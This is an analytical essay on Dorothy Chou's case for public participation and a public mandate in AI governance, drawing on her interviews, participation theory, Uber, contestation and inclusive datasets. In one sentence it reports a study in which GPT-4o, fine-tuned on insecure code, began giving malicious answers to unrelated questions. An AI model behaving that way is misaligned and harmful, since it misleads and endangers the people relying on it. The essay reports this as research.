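# Dorothy Chou on public participation in AI governance

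## Who Dorothy Chou is and what public participation means

Dorothy Chou is a technology policy and communications specialist who spent about nine years at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where she led public affairs and later public engagement. She argues that AI should enter society with the public's backing, which she calls a public mandate. She also wants people whom technology companies have usually left out to help decide how those companies build AI and where they use it.

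Her whole career has been on the company side of that relationship. According to her biography on Designing with AI's *Dorothy Chou*, a podcast page, she spent seven years in communications and public policy at Google, ran corporate communications at the file-storage company Dropbox, and worked on policy at the ride-hailing company Uber, covering consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars. Her time at Uber seems to have left her with doubts. In Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive*, a podcast interview with a former colleague, she wondered whether the company could have worked with the transport sector instead of simply disrupting it.

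Chou was Head of Public Affairs at DeepMind and then ran its Public Engagement Lab. Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou* describes the Lab's work as imagining what futures with AI could look like. UCLPartners (2026) describes her job there as strategy and partnerships across health, science and public institutions. UCLPartners, which connects new technology to Britain's National Health Service, made her its chair from the end of February 2026. A later biography, UCLPartners' *Dorothy Chou*, lists her as a strategic adviser to DeepMind and its former Director of Public Engagement. Existential Hope's *How tech can earn public trust* says she led the Lab for nine years, but that is probably her whole time at the company, since she still had the public affairs title in early 2023.

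Public engagement, the term used in the job titles, covers every contact between an organisation and the public, including talks and exhibitions that involve no decisions. Public participation is narrower and means that people outside a lab or a government take part in decisions about AI, with some influence on the result. Chou's argument is about participation, which a company can leave out even if it does a great deal of engagement.

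### The Transparency Report

Her best-known work at Google falls just short of participation. In April 2010 Google launched a web tool that counted the demands governments made of it. The first figures covered July to December 2009, and Google promised new ones every six months (Google, 2010). For each country the tool gave the number of requests for users' data, the number of requests to remove content, and the number of removal requests Google had turned down. It did not give the number of data requests turned down, which Google wrote that it could not yet provide in a useful way. The company's chief legal officer, David Drummond, signed the announcement, which does not mention Chou. Later biographies credit her with creating the report, including one at UCLPartners, which adds that nearly 90 companies now use the format.

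In *More transparency into government requests*, Chou (2012) introduced the fifth set of figures, for the second half of 2011. On average, Google had complied with 65 percent of court orders to remove content and 47 percent of less formal requests. Spanish regulators had asked it to remove 270 search results that linked to blogs and newspaper articles about individuals and public figures, including mayors and prosecutors. A Polish public institution had asked it to remove links to a site that criticised the institution. Google refused both requests. By then the report also covered disruptions to Google's services in different countries and copyright holders' requests to remove search results.

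Outsiders could use these figures. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal aid group for journalists, highlighted that US government agencies had asked Google in those six months to remove 6,192 items and to hand over information from 12,243 user accounts. Google's critics had already used an earlier set of figures. In *As governments tap user data, Google transparency lags*, Consumer Watchdog welcomed the second report but complained that it was little better than the first.

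But Consumer Watchdog could only complain, because Google decided which requests to grant, what to count and when to count something new. A privacy campaigner who thought 65 percent was too high could write to a newspaper, lobby a legislator or switch to another search engine. The figures would make any of these more effective, but none gave the campaigner a say in how Google handled the next request. Chou wrote that she hoped the data would contribute to a debate about "how government behaviors are shaping our web", so she was inviting people to judge governments at least as much as Google.

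### Degrees of influence

On Tech'ed Up, Chou called participation a huge problem that the technology industry had not figured out. She has not offered a scale for how much say the public should have. The usual scale comes from town planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs, and she did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. In her view, only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, gave people real power. The International Association for Public Participation later drew up a simpler version with five steps: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower.

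Imagine a lab that must decide whether to release a voice assistant it knows understands some accents poorly. In *Can AI help save the world?*, an interview cited as Chou (2024) but dating from 2022, Chou said that lots of people still find that voice systems do not recognise them. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that speech recognition from five large companies got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones. Suppose the lab's assistant does about as badly with Glaswegians as those systems did with Black Americans.

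At a minimum, the lab can inform people by publishing the error rate for each accent along with the launch date. A Glaswegian can then decide not to buy the product, and a journalist can write about it. Google's users were in roughly the same position after the Transparency Report.

If the lab consults, it surveys a few hundred Glaswegians before launch and learns that they can tolerate a misheard song title but not a misheard bank payment. Under the association's version of the scale, the lab must listen to them and explain how their answers affected its decision, but it can still launch on the planned day without changing anything.

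Involving people means developing the options with them. Glaswegian speakers choose test phrases with the engineers and say which errors are serious. They also help draft the options, such as launching now, launching with music and timers but no banking, or waiting until the gap has halved. They can add options that nobody in the lab had thought of, though the lab still makes the final choice.

To share the decision, the lab has to give up the power to launch alone. A joint panel of staff and speakers sets a maximum error rate, and the lab cannot launch until the panel agrees. Arnstein calls this partnership. The association's "collaborate" is weaker, because the organisation still makes the final decision and promises only to follow people's advice as far as possible.

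Finally, the lab can let the speakers make the decision. It commits in advance to follow their panel's decision, so if the panel chooses to wait, the lab waits, even if a rival launched that morning.

The large jump on the scale is from involving people to sharing the decision with them. Until it shares the decision, a lab can listen carefully, learn a lot and improve the product, yet still do what it had planned. So the quickest way to place a real exercise on the scale is to ask what happens if the public says no and the lab wants to go ahead. Arnstein's bottom rungs, manipulation and therapy, also have equivalents here. A lab that puts two Glaswegians on an advisory board for the sake of the press release is practising manipulation. One that offers them lessons in speaking clearly is practising therapy, Arnstein's term for treating the participants as the problem to be fixed.

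A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is not always better. Writing about health care in 2006, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum objected that the ladder measures power and misses much else that makes involvement worthwhile, including the different kinds of knowledge people bring. The Glaswegian panel knows the harm a misheard payment can do, but it may not know whether three more months of training would fix the problem. The ladder also doesn't cover who should be on the panel, and the millions of people whom the assistant already understands well might not want to wait for it.

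### Choosing the participants

The cheapest option is a stakeholder roundtable. The host invites people for what they know or whom they represent, such as a linguist, the manager of a bank's call centre, someone from a disability charity and a Glasgow community group. They are not drawn by lot and are not a sample of the public. The host is free to do what it likes with the notes. DeepMind was holding such meetings with different industries when Chou spoke to Tech'ed Up. A good roundtable can reveal a problem that the engineers missed, but the host chooses the guests, and their views do not show how many people would accept the launch.

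Two other methods choose participants at random and rely on deliberation, in which people receive information, hear other views and give reasons before reaching a judgement. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think about a question if it had time to study it. Researchers survey a representative sample, then bring its members together, typically for a weekend, with balanced briefing papers, moderated small groups and a chance to question experts who disagree. At the end, the members answer the same survey again. They do not have to agree, and the results are reported as before-and-after figures. Electricity companies in Texas ran eight of these polls, none of them binding, in the late 1990s. By Fishkin's account, the average share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable power rose from 52 to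 84 percent, and investment in wind followed.

A citizens' assembly sits for longer, often over several months, and its members hear evidence, write recommendations together and vote on them. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the members match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. The sponsor then decides what to do with the recommendations. In 2004 British Columbia set up an assembly of about 160 citizens to consider how the province elects its legislature, and had promised to put any proposal for change to a referendum. It held the referendum in 2005, and 57.7 percent of voters said yes, just short of the 60 percent that the government had required. In France, President Macron promised the 150 members of a climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them.

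A method's place on the ladder therefore depends on how much power it gives participants, not on its name. An assembly is an elaborate form of consultation if its sponsor can shelve the result. Companies don't usually give roundtables a veto, but a roundtable that had one would share in the decision.

Random selection is also a problem for anyone who, like Chou, cares most about the people usually left out. If one person in fifty has an accent that the assistant cannot follow, an exactly representative assembly of 100 includes two of them. Deliberation gives them a better chance than an opinion poll would to explain the problem to the other 98, but they will lose any vote on a measure that only they have an interest in passing. The organiser can recruit more of them, but the assembly will then no longer be representative of the public.

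### Her interviews

Chou has made her case mostly in conversation, and four interviews carry most of it.

The earliest is the one for "20/30 Visions", a series from the investment firm Bridges. Bridges Fund Management's *Tapping the impact potential of Artificial Intelligence, with DeepMind’s Dorothy Chou* (2022) is dated 9 November 2022 and offers both the video and a written version. The written version's web address contains 2024, probably because of a later upload, but the text fits the 2022 date. Chou talks about language models without mentioning ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three weeks later, and the company is still called just DeepMind, as it was until Google merged it with another of its AI teams in April 2023. She was therefore calling for a new social contract around AI before most people had used a chatbot. The written version leaves out the interviewer's questions, so a reader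 cannot tell which subjects she brought up herself.

The Tech'ed Up episode is undated, but its content suggests it was recorded between February and April 2023. Chou recommends Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, which came out on 9 February 2023, and the host introduces her company as DeepMind, the name it used until it became Google DeepMind that April. In the full transcript, which is public, Chou thinks aloud about participation at some length. The host, Niki Christoff, is an old friend who had worked with Chou at Google and Uber, and rarely pushes back.

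The conversation on Designing with AI runs for just over an hour. The host recorded it before the 2024 US presidential election and published it afterwards, with a short summary and timestamps but no transcript. The title, "Renegotiating the social contract", repeats an idea from the Bridges interview. One timestamp marks a passage on creating change when people's needs and business needs seem to conflict, a key issue for public participation, but the summary does not include her answer.

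The latest is the Existential Hope podcast of 2026. The host already describes Chou as chair of UCLPartners, and the newsletter announcing the episode advertises a prize with a 31 July deadline, so the episode appeared between the end of February and the end of July. Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust* directs readers to a full transcript on the podcast's site. The summaries are in the host's words, not Chou's, including the line that AI companies are about to repeat a public engagement mistake that biotech has already made. About half of the 43-minute episode concerns science and how to fund it, going by Existential Hope's chapter times.

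Chou gave the first three interviews while she worked at DeepMind, two of them as its head of public affairs. She told Tech'ed Up that the job, on a good day, means translating the public interest to the company as well as talking to policymakers and the public. She may well have done it that way, but she was still a spokesperson, so her remarks about what DeepMind was doing at the time are the company's account of itself.

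## Why she says AI needs a public mandate

On Tech'ed Up, while describing DeepMind's industry roundtables, Chou said that companies should not impose technology on society and should want a public mandate for it. She did not define the phrase. In politics, a mandate is the authority a party claims for its programme after winning an election. By analogy, a lab with a mandate could say that the public had agreed to its technology, not just that nobody had stopped it.

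She gives her reasons at various points in that conversation and in the Bridges interview a few months earlier, but she has never put them in order. The steps below are a rough arrangement of them as an argument. The first five come from Tech'ed Up and the last from both interviews.

1. AI can entrench existing power or disrupt it, and it spreads very quickly, partly because nobody has to lay new pipes for it.
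2. The scientists who build AI are the main people who can forecast its effects, so moral responsibility cannot rest with government alone.
3. Government still matters, because voters choose it and its job is to define the public interest in line with what they want.
4. Laws that go into detail about how AI works today may be obsolete by the time they take effect.
5. Unions and the media, where people used to argue out changes like this, have weakened.
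6. Society therefore needs new public spaces for the argument, and has to renegotiate the social contract.

Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau each justified government by a social contract, an agreement among the people who live under it. Chou uses the term more loosely, and her meaning shifts. In 2022 she told Bridges that people needed to discuss what they want AI to do, how it should fit into daily life and how policy could make its results fairer. She also asked which tasks should run at a computer's speed instead of a human's, and what recourse people would have when something went wrong. On Tech'ed Up she talked about who is responsible, and wanted scientists, companies and governments to renegotiate their roles. The public has to take part in a discussion of what AI is for, but scientists and officials could divide up responsibility among themselves. She said the dialogue between scientists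 and officials had never been more important.

### Who can foresee the effects

Chou blames the old division of responsibility on John Rawls, the American philosopher who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. On Tech'ed Up, she said Rawls argued that scientists should keep innovating, companies should keep supporting them and government should regulate. She added that most American systems rest on his book, but this cannot be literally true because the US constitution is nearly two centuries older.

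Rawls also had a division of labour, though his did not assign roles to scientists and companies, and it is easy to see how Chou got from his to hers. He wrote about what he called the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution, markets, property rules and other main institutions that shape how people's lives go. These institutions have to be just. If they are, individuals and associations can pursue their own aims within the rules and leave the institutions to correct any unfairness that builds up.

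Chou's version leaves out the duties individuals still have. For Rawls, everyone has a duty not to harm others, and to support just institutions and help create ones that do not exist yet, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. An engineer who knew a system was dangerous but said nothing because regulation was the government's job could not use Rawls to justify her silence.

Her version also leaves out Rawls's reason for the division. He thought that many individually fair deals could add up to an unfair society, and that the people making them could not see far enough ahead to prevent it. Chou thinks AI's builders can see further than anyone else. If she is right, Rawls's reason for leaving the corrections to institutions is much weaker for AI. The philosopher G. A. Cohen reached a similar conclusion in 1997 with a different argument, that a just society depends on the choices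 people make within the rules as well as on the rules.

But she is probably only half right about foresight. Builders usually learn of a system's technical faults before anyone else, but they have less of an advantage in predicting what people will do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and its staff later said the response surprised them. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that new uses and side effects of general-purpose models keep emerging after release. A secondary school teacher could have predicted ChatGPT's effect on homework at least as well as a machine learning researcher.

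That supports Chou's conclusion, even though it undermines her premise. If builders could foresee everything, they could fulfil their responsibility by thinking hard and warning the government. Builders need to talk to teachers because teachers know things builders don't. Builders also stand to gain from whatever power AI gives its owners, so even a lab with perfect foresight would need someone else to check its decisions.

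### Markets, norms and law

Chou takes her account of how to change an industry from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig described four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Smoking is one of his examples. The law forbids selling cigarettes to children, norms discourage people from lighting up in a friend's car, and the price limits how many packs they buy. Architecture is how the product is made, including how much nicotine a cigarette contains. On the internet, the architecture is the software.

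On Tech'ed Up, Chou named markets, norms among companies, and laws, which she said scale up the behaviour people want to see. Her market example was Atomico, the European venture capital firm with which she was an angel investor. When Atomico leads an investment, it writes environmental, social and diversity requirements into the terms. For norms, she suggested AI conferences could set requirements for the papers they accept. She wanted laws that would still work after the technology had changed. She also thought investors, executives and boards were affecting how AI enters society much faster than governments were.

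She called these the main routes to change, not the only ones, but architecture is an odd omission. A lab sets rules for millions of people, without a law or a vote, when it decides which requests its chatbot will refuse or which languages it handles well. This point, which comes straight from Lessig, may be the best reason for wanting a public mandate.

The market and norm examples also leave out most of the public. A founder and an investor agree the terms of an investment between themselves, and researchers decide what their conferences will accept. The terms may be good, and Chou is probably right that they take effect faster than a statute. But someone who wanted AI kept out of her children's school would have no more say than before.

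### Elections as a mandate

An obvious reply to Chou is that the public can already give mandates by electing a legislature. On this view, a company may sell any product the legislature has not restricted, and a lab that seeks a separate mandate is taking over part of the legislature's job.

Chou accepts some of this. She complained on Tech'ed Up that technology companies have not treated government as important, even though elected officials are "literally your biggest user signal". In the industry, a user signal is evidence of what customers want. The comparison is an effective way to get an engineer's attention, but it understates democracy's authority, because a company can weigh one signal against another but has to obey the law.

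Her better answer is that election results show very little about what voters think of AI. Someone who votes for a party because of its health policy has not approved of chatbots in schools. Politicians could help by telling people what they would do with the technology, but Chou told Bridges that few were offering a vision of the future or a conversation about it, and that this made it hard for companies to know what role to play. National borders are another problem, though she does not raise it. People in Nairobi who use DeepMind's systems do not vote in London, where it is based, or in California, where its parent company is.

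Her fear of obsolete laws has some support. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The draft went out of date, but legislators fixed it by adding those rules before the Act came into force in August 2024. A legislature can also write broad duties and leave the details to a regulator, which is close to what Chou wants. The speed of AI is a good argument for flexible laws, but they don't require a new public forum.

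The decline of unions and newspapers strengthens her case for a public mandate. In the United States, the share of workers in a union fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 10.1 percent in 2022, and newspapers cut more than half their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020. Chou said on Tech'ed Up that people used to work these things out in unions, especially in Europe. Elections every four or five years would not replace that role, even if they worked perfectly.

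### Uber and the chance to refuse

Chou uses Uber as her example of a technology imposed on the public. On Tech'ed Up, she suggested that the company could have partnered with the transport sector. The host asked if she meant instead of throwing cease-and-desist letters in the trash, and she said, "Exactly." California's regulator and San Francisco's transport agency had sent the company a cease-and-desist order in October 2010, a few months after it launched there as UberCab. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. California wrote its first rules for ride-hailing in 2013. By then, the service had many customers who would have been angry to lose it.

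Cohen and Suzor also use Uber as an example, but they focus on who controlled it. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, held shares with extra votes and controlled three board seats. The company grew quickly and had many scandals, but the board diluted his power only after a public relations crisis in 2017. More conversations with the transport sector would not have changed any of that, since Kalanick could have ignored what he heard.

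Partnership also has a problem, because a company can have the backing of an industry or of the public without having both. In 2010 the transport sector included taxi companies, which had strong reasons to keep Uber out. Many passengers liked Uber because it had not waited for the taxi companies' approval.

Those passengers also couldn't have said in 2009 whether they wanted Uber, because they had never tried it. This is a serious problem for any mandate that has to come before release. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the general point in 1980 that while a technology is new enough to change easily, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. In an example Chou gives, her mother, a scientist, tried ChatGPT the night before the Tech'ed Up recording and complained that it gave no citations and answered differently in Chinese.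 A lab should want this kind of criticism, and her mother could make it because OpenAI had already released the product.

Chou replies that companies can test a system with more and more people before opening it to everyone. That would let some of the public judge the system from experience, but it leaves open what happens if they dislike it.

She has not said what would count as a refusal. On Tech'ed Up she doubted that any policymaker would choose to put AI away while other countries continued with it. She was more open to delay, and when she asked herself whether everyone should have ChatGPT right away, she answered "Maybe not." By her account, DeepMind was asking at its roundtables how each industry would incorporate the technology. A nurse who thinks her ward should not use it at all has no good way to answer that question. A lab that calls the meeting also chooses the question, and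 it is unlikely to choose one that could end its product.

Uber did once face a clear refusal, in May 2016, when voters in Austin, Texas, chose to keep the city's rules for ride-hailing drivers, which included fingerprint checks. Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign to replace the rules and lost by 56 percent to 44. Both stopped operating in the city within days. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules, and the companies returned. Voters had made the first decision, and elected legislators made the second. Anyone who wants a public mandate for AI has to decide which public can give it, by what margin, and whether a larger public can overrule a smaller one.

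### Trust and permission

Some of Chou's remarks suggest that she wants something easier to get than permission. On Tech'ed Up she said that the roundtables were how "you bring people along with you", and that public affairs work should make technology useful in a way that earns and keeps people's trust. A company that brings people along has already chosen its goal. It might listen to them about how to reach that goal, and it might deserve their trust, but it has not asked whether they want it to pursue the goal at all.

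People can give either trust or permission without the other. A patient may trust a surgeon completely and still refuse the operation, or may doubt the surgeon but agree because there is no better choice. A lab that measured its mandate by asking people whether they trusted it could therefore get a high score for a product they did not want.

Her 2026 warning that AI companies are about to repeat biotech's mistake raises the same question. The Existential Hope summary calls it a mistake of public engagement, and the Foresight Institute calls it one of public trust. Neither explains what biotech did wrong. If biotech companies explained themselves badly, AI companies need to communicate better, but if they sold products that people had never had a chance to reject, better communication will not help. The host complains that the technology industry has never been good at talking to the people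 it builds for, which suggests the mistake was poor communication, but those are not Chou's words.

The episode also has a chapter on why public imagination matters as much as public policy. Chou has held a version of that view since at least 2022, when she told Bridges that people needed to imagine together what they wanted society to look like before deciding how technology could help. Starting there would be better than starting with a finished product, because people could still say they wanted something else.

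### The power to challenge decisions

Cohen and Suzor, who work at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, think that even a well-run consultation is not enough, because people also need to be able to contest a company's decisions. That means organising against them and challenging them through channels the company does not control. They borrow the idea from democratic theory. Citizens can vote out a government, and between elections they can take it to court or complain to an ombudsman. Knowing this gives officials a reason to pay attention before anyone complains.

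A company that runs its own consultation picks the participants and the subject, and judges afterwards which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor add that a push for consensus can hide disagreement, particularly when some participants are more used to speaking in meetings than others. For a general-purpose model, the organisers may not know whom to invite, because they cannot tell who will use it or be affected by it. A right to challenge the decision later gives some protection to people who were not consulted. Chou has said surprisingly little about such a right, given how much she cares about those people.

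Cohen and Suzor say people need three things before they can contest a decision. One is being able to organise, but most existing ways to appeal against an AI system's decisions are for individual complaints. Group lawsuits are difficult too, because courts often want proof of a specific injury and of the company's responsibility for it. The article's best example of successful pressure involves a government scheme, Australia's "robodebt", which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Exposing it took a combination of complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class action lawsuits and several official inquiries.

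They also need power to be divided, so that somebody inside or near the company can slow it down. This takes more than a change in formal structure. OpenAI's non-profit board had formal authority over the company and removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon returned after staff threatened to resign and investors applied pressure. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear and persuasive reasons. Google closed its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the appointments. Cohen and Suzor want several bodies that can check one another and must explain themselves, and they want the people who do the checking to be protected from dismissal.

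Finally, people need information that does not come from the company, because what a firm chooses to publish can steer its critics. When platforms opened archives of political advertisements, for example, what they contained influenced what journalists covered during elections. Google's Transparency Report had the same limitation. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent audits, public databases where people can report harm, and a version of freedom of information requests for AI companies.

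None of this replaces consultation, and it has drawbacks. Challenging a company takes time and money, which the people with the most to complain about often lack. Dividing power slows down good decisions as well as bad ones. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to challenge by everyone, and that a medical system will need a different arrangement from a chatbot.

Chou comes closest to this position when she asks what recourse people will have if something goes wrong, but she has not said what it should be. Her point about unions could help her answer that. A union can strike, and a newspaper can print what a company wanted to keep quiet. The new public spaces she wants would need similar power to replace what she says society has lost.

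Hollywood writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, soon after Chou's Tech'ed Up interview. The strike was partly over AI and lasted 148 days. Under the contract that followed, studios cannot require writers to use AI tools, and must tell them when material they are given was generated by AI.

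## Whose voices she wants included and what labs should change

Chou is mostly concerned with people who, unlike the Hollywood writers, have no union or similar body to bargain for them. In 2022 she told Bridges that DeepMind's policy work had two priorities. One was to close the "knowledge gap" by helping people understand what AI can do and then imagine the future together. The other was to close the "participation gap" by bringing in people who had traditionally been left out of the discussion, so that they could talk about how AI affects their communities.

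A lab can close the knowledge gap with a good lecture, but to close the participation gap it has to listen to people and may have to change its plans. A farmer who watches a film about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learns something but gains no influence. Chou also wanted people to understand the technology "in its best form", which would be poor preparation for judging it, because someone deciding whether a hospital should use an AI system also needs to hear about its worst form.

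### The argument from generality

On Tech'ed Up, Chou used DeepMind's goal of artificial general intelligence to argue for inclusion. She asked whether a system's makers can really call it general if it does not serve people at the margins. She added that companies often release technology that works for most people and is "good enough" for everybody else, and that those others are the same population each time.

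This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a voice assistant understands 98 percent of requests from nine-tenths of its users and 60 percent from the remaining tenth. Its average is 94.2 percent, which looks fine. A one-point improvement for the majority raises that average by 0.9 points, as much as a nine-point improvement for the minority. A team judged on the average will therefore often work on the majority first. Companies also tend to use similar data and similar testers, so their products often fail the same people. All five speech systems in the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues did worse for Black speakers.

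The word "general" supports her argument less than it seems to. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, described the aim as technology that can do many different things, according to Mai (2024), in *Building AI that benefits humanity*. A system could do many tasks and still mishear many people in Glasgow. Chou could fairly reply that someone who can follow only one accent has not mastered listening. But no system will ever work equally well for everyone, so her test needs a minimum standard, and she has not given one. Her complaint about repeated injustice is stronger, and it would apply just as well to a company that had no interest in general intelligence.

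Her examples come from 2022 systems. She told Bridges that she had been trying out an index of AI-generated images. The name Scarlett Johansson produced an accurate likeness, Serena Williams produced "fairly brutalist depictions of a black woman", and Gemma Chan produced Asian fetish images. She blamed these pictures, like the failures of voice recognition, on who builds the systems and who labels the data. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes similar results from a contest held there a year later. When asked for computer scientists winning an award, the image generator Midjourney produced almost only younger white men.

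Companies have since tried to correct the problem Chou described, not always well. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced images of Black Vikings and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

### The Obsidian Collection

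Chou's favourite example of a better remedy is the Obsidian Collection, a Chicago non-profit that digitises the archives of Black American newspapers. She said on Tech'ed Up that its founder asked her son to look up an incident from her childhood on Google, and he found nothing. When the founder did find events from her community online, outsiders had often written the accounts.

Other versions differ a little. Mic's *Obsidian Collection Archives is digitizing the rich photo legacy* also begins with a conversation between the founder, Angela Ford, and her son, but they discuss Ford's grandmother, who moved to Chicago in 1936 and founded a modelling school. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Archives of Historic Black Newspapers Are Going Digital*, Ford looks for clippings about her grandmother at the *Chicago Defender* and finds the archive in bad shape. The failed Google search may be Chou's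 embellishment or another part of the same story. In every version, the history existed on paper and was hard for outsiders to reach.

After the *Defender* is scanned, its photographs still need to be described. Chicago magazine printed a *Defender* photograph from 1983 of Harold Washington and Charles Hayes with a young Carol Moseley Braun. A contractor who labels pictures for a technology company might write "two men and a woman". A longtime *Defender* reader could add that Washington became Chicago's first Black mayor that year, that Hayes took over his seat in Congress, and that Moseley Braun later became the first Black woman in the US Senate. A search engine can find the picture under those names only if somebody writes them down. Ford told the magazine that she was excited about giving Google more accurate descriptions of African American images.

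Chou admits that technology companies dislike this kind of work because it is hard to scale quickly. By February 2021, about six years after Ford had the idea, her team had made over 250,000 images, articles and other items public, according to Talks at Google (2021). That is a lot for a small archive, but far less than the billions of images a large model may train on. One way to speed up the work is to involve the community in building the tools as well. The University of California, Santa Barbara leads a $750,000 project to develop AI for opening up scattered archives of nineteenth-century Black newspapers, with community participation as part of the design.

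### Contrasting datasets

Chou said on Tech'ed Up that a fair system does not need a perfect picture of the world. Developers can start with a reference dataset and then expose the system to contrasting ones, which change how it works, so even small archives can matter. She thinks a perfect dataset is impossible anyway, partly because society's ethical standards keep changing.

This is roughly how fine-tuning works. Developers first train a model on a huge general dataset, then continue on a much smaller one. They adjust the model to reduce its errors on the new examples, so a modest amount of data at the end can have a large effect. In 2023 Shefali Garg and colleagues at Google used a small amount of African American English to train a classifier, which picked out similar speech from a large store of untranscribed recordings. Fine-tuning on that selection cut the gap in error rates between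 African American and mainstream American English by 38.5 percent, without reducing accuracy for mainstream speakers. That is good evidence for Chou's claim, though the small dataset helped only because there was a large store of recordings to search.

Google also paid attention to who controls such data. In September 2023, *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) announced a joint project with Howard, a historically Black university in Washington. In June 2025 Howard released the result, more than 600 hours of speech from 32 states. The researchers held community events with local Black panellists and then invited people to contribute recordings over three weeks. They found little natural African American English in existing speech data, because Black users had learned to change their voices so that the machines would recognise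 their speech. A company that studied only its own product's recordings would therefore underestimate how badly the product worked.

Howard's announcement includes no error rates from before and after training, so it shows that a community can build a contrasting dataset but not how much this one helps. Training on a small dataset can also have unintended effects. In research from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Chou is right that a small dataset can change a large model, but developers still have to check what else has changed, and the people whose speech or history they used are well placed to help.

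### Testing before wide release

Chou's first proposal for labs is staged release, opening a system to successively larger groups and testing it at each step. She said on Tech'ed Up that companies should not run beta tests on the public. She argued that there is a whole spectrum between fully closed and fully open, and that developers should test rigorously with many people to make sure a system works for them before releasing it to everyone. The lab does this work and may have to delay its launch. She did not say who should choose the testers or what result would stop a release.

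Around the time of that interview, Google was opening Bard, its first public chatbot, in stages. Selected testers got it in February 2023, and in March adults in the United States and Britain could join a waiting list. By May Google had dropped the list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories. But people who join a waiting list for a chatbot are mostly enthusiasts, and letting in more of them does not show whether the chatbot works for someone with a rare accent or a disability.

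Later releases followed a similar pattern. In November 2025 Google put Gemini 3 Pro in its chatbot app on the day it announced the model, but gave a more powerful reasoning mode, Deep Think, to safety testers before paying subscribers. It was sensible to hold back the system that seemed more dangerous. But Chou also asked whom a system would fail, and subscribers are no more likely to discover that than Bard's enthusiasts were.

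DeepMind's scientific work came closer to her ideal. Mai reports that the company consulted outside bioethics experts and a wide range of other people from early on about the effects of releasing AlphaFold. In a 2024 panel for investors in Stockholm, published by the podcast Billion Dollar Moves, Chou said DeepMind had also held back its first language model paper until it could publish a list of potential harms with it. She conceded that OpenAI could take risks that a company owned by Google could not. The restraint she described was therefore partly a big company's caution, and it may not last if smaller companies compete with DeepMind.

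Mai's article also quotes Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, who observed that "now a model is released, and it's available worldwide", and concluded that communities had to be ready for it. Her remark does not fit easily with staged release, and it differs from Chou's view that companies should get the system ready for the communities.

Even a lab that tests carefully will miss some groups. Chou mentioned DeepMind research on fairness for characteristics that nobody can observe, such as sexuality. A lab can compare error rates for gay and straight users only if it knows users' sexuality, and in some countries a list of gay users would put them in danger. Relying on testers to volunteer what they have noticed is safer than keeping a database, but it cannot produce a reliable error rate.

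### Talks with disrupted industries

Chou also wants labs to consult the industries that AI is likely to disrupt, as DeepMind did at its roundtables. Sandro Gianella of OpenAI said on the Stockholm panel that the company was asking filmmakers and artists how to introduce its video generator, Sora, responsibly. OpenAI had shown Sora publicly but had not released it as a product.

That November, some of the artists with early access to Sora protested by giving the public a way to use it. They complained that OpenAI was getting free testing and good publicity from them. OpenAI suspended access within hours and released the product two weeks later. Chou has not said who speaks for an industry, and the answer could change the advice completely. A film studio may welcome cheaper special effects that would put its effects artists out of work.

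### Bounties for bias

Chou said on Tech'ed Up that AI needs a system for bias like the one software companies have long used to pay outsiders for finding security flaws. The finder reports the flaw privately, gets a reward based on its severity, and typically gives the company 90 days to fix it before publishing. Applied to bias, the system would reward people who are good at breaking a product and give the company a reason to listen to them.

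Twitter had already tried the idea in the summer of 2021, when it offered $7,000 in prizes to people who found harms in its image-cropping system, as reported in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The winning entry showed that the system preferred slim, young, light-skinned faces. Twitter cut the team behind the contest, led by Rumman Chowdhury, in November 2022, a few months before Chou recommended the idea.

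It has not spread far since. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes, all temporary contests run by American organisations, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. One was closed to the public. By October 2025, Google alone had paid over $430,000 for AI-related flaws through its ordinary reward programmes, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

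Google has expanded the security part of Chou's idea but mostly declined to reward reports about what its models say. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, announced a bug bounty for generative AI, and in 2025 Google gave AI its own reward programme. But it told people to report worries about a model's answers through the feedback button in the product, and told SecurityWeek that it did not think a reward programme was "the right format" for such issues. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records details such as the model version, which staff need for retraining. The button makes sense for diagnosis, but a person who finds a pattern across a thousand answers cannot easily explain it with a thumbs-down, and Google does not pay for that work.

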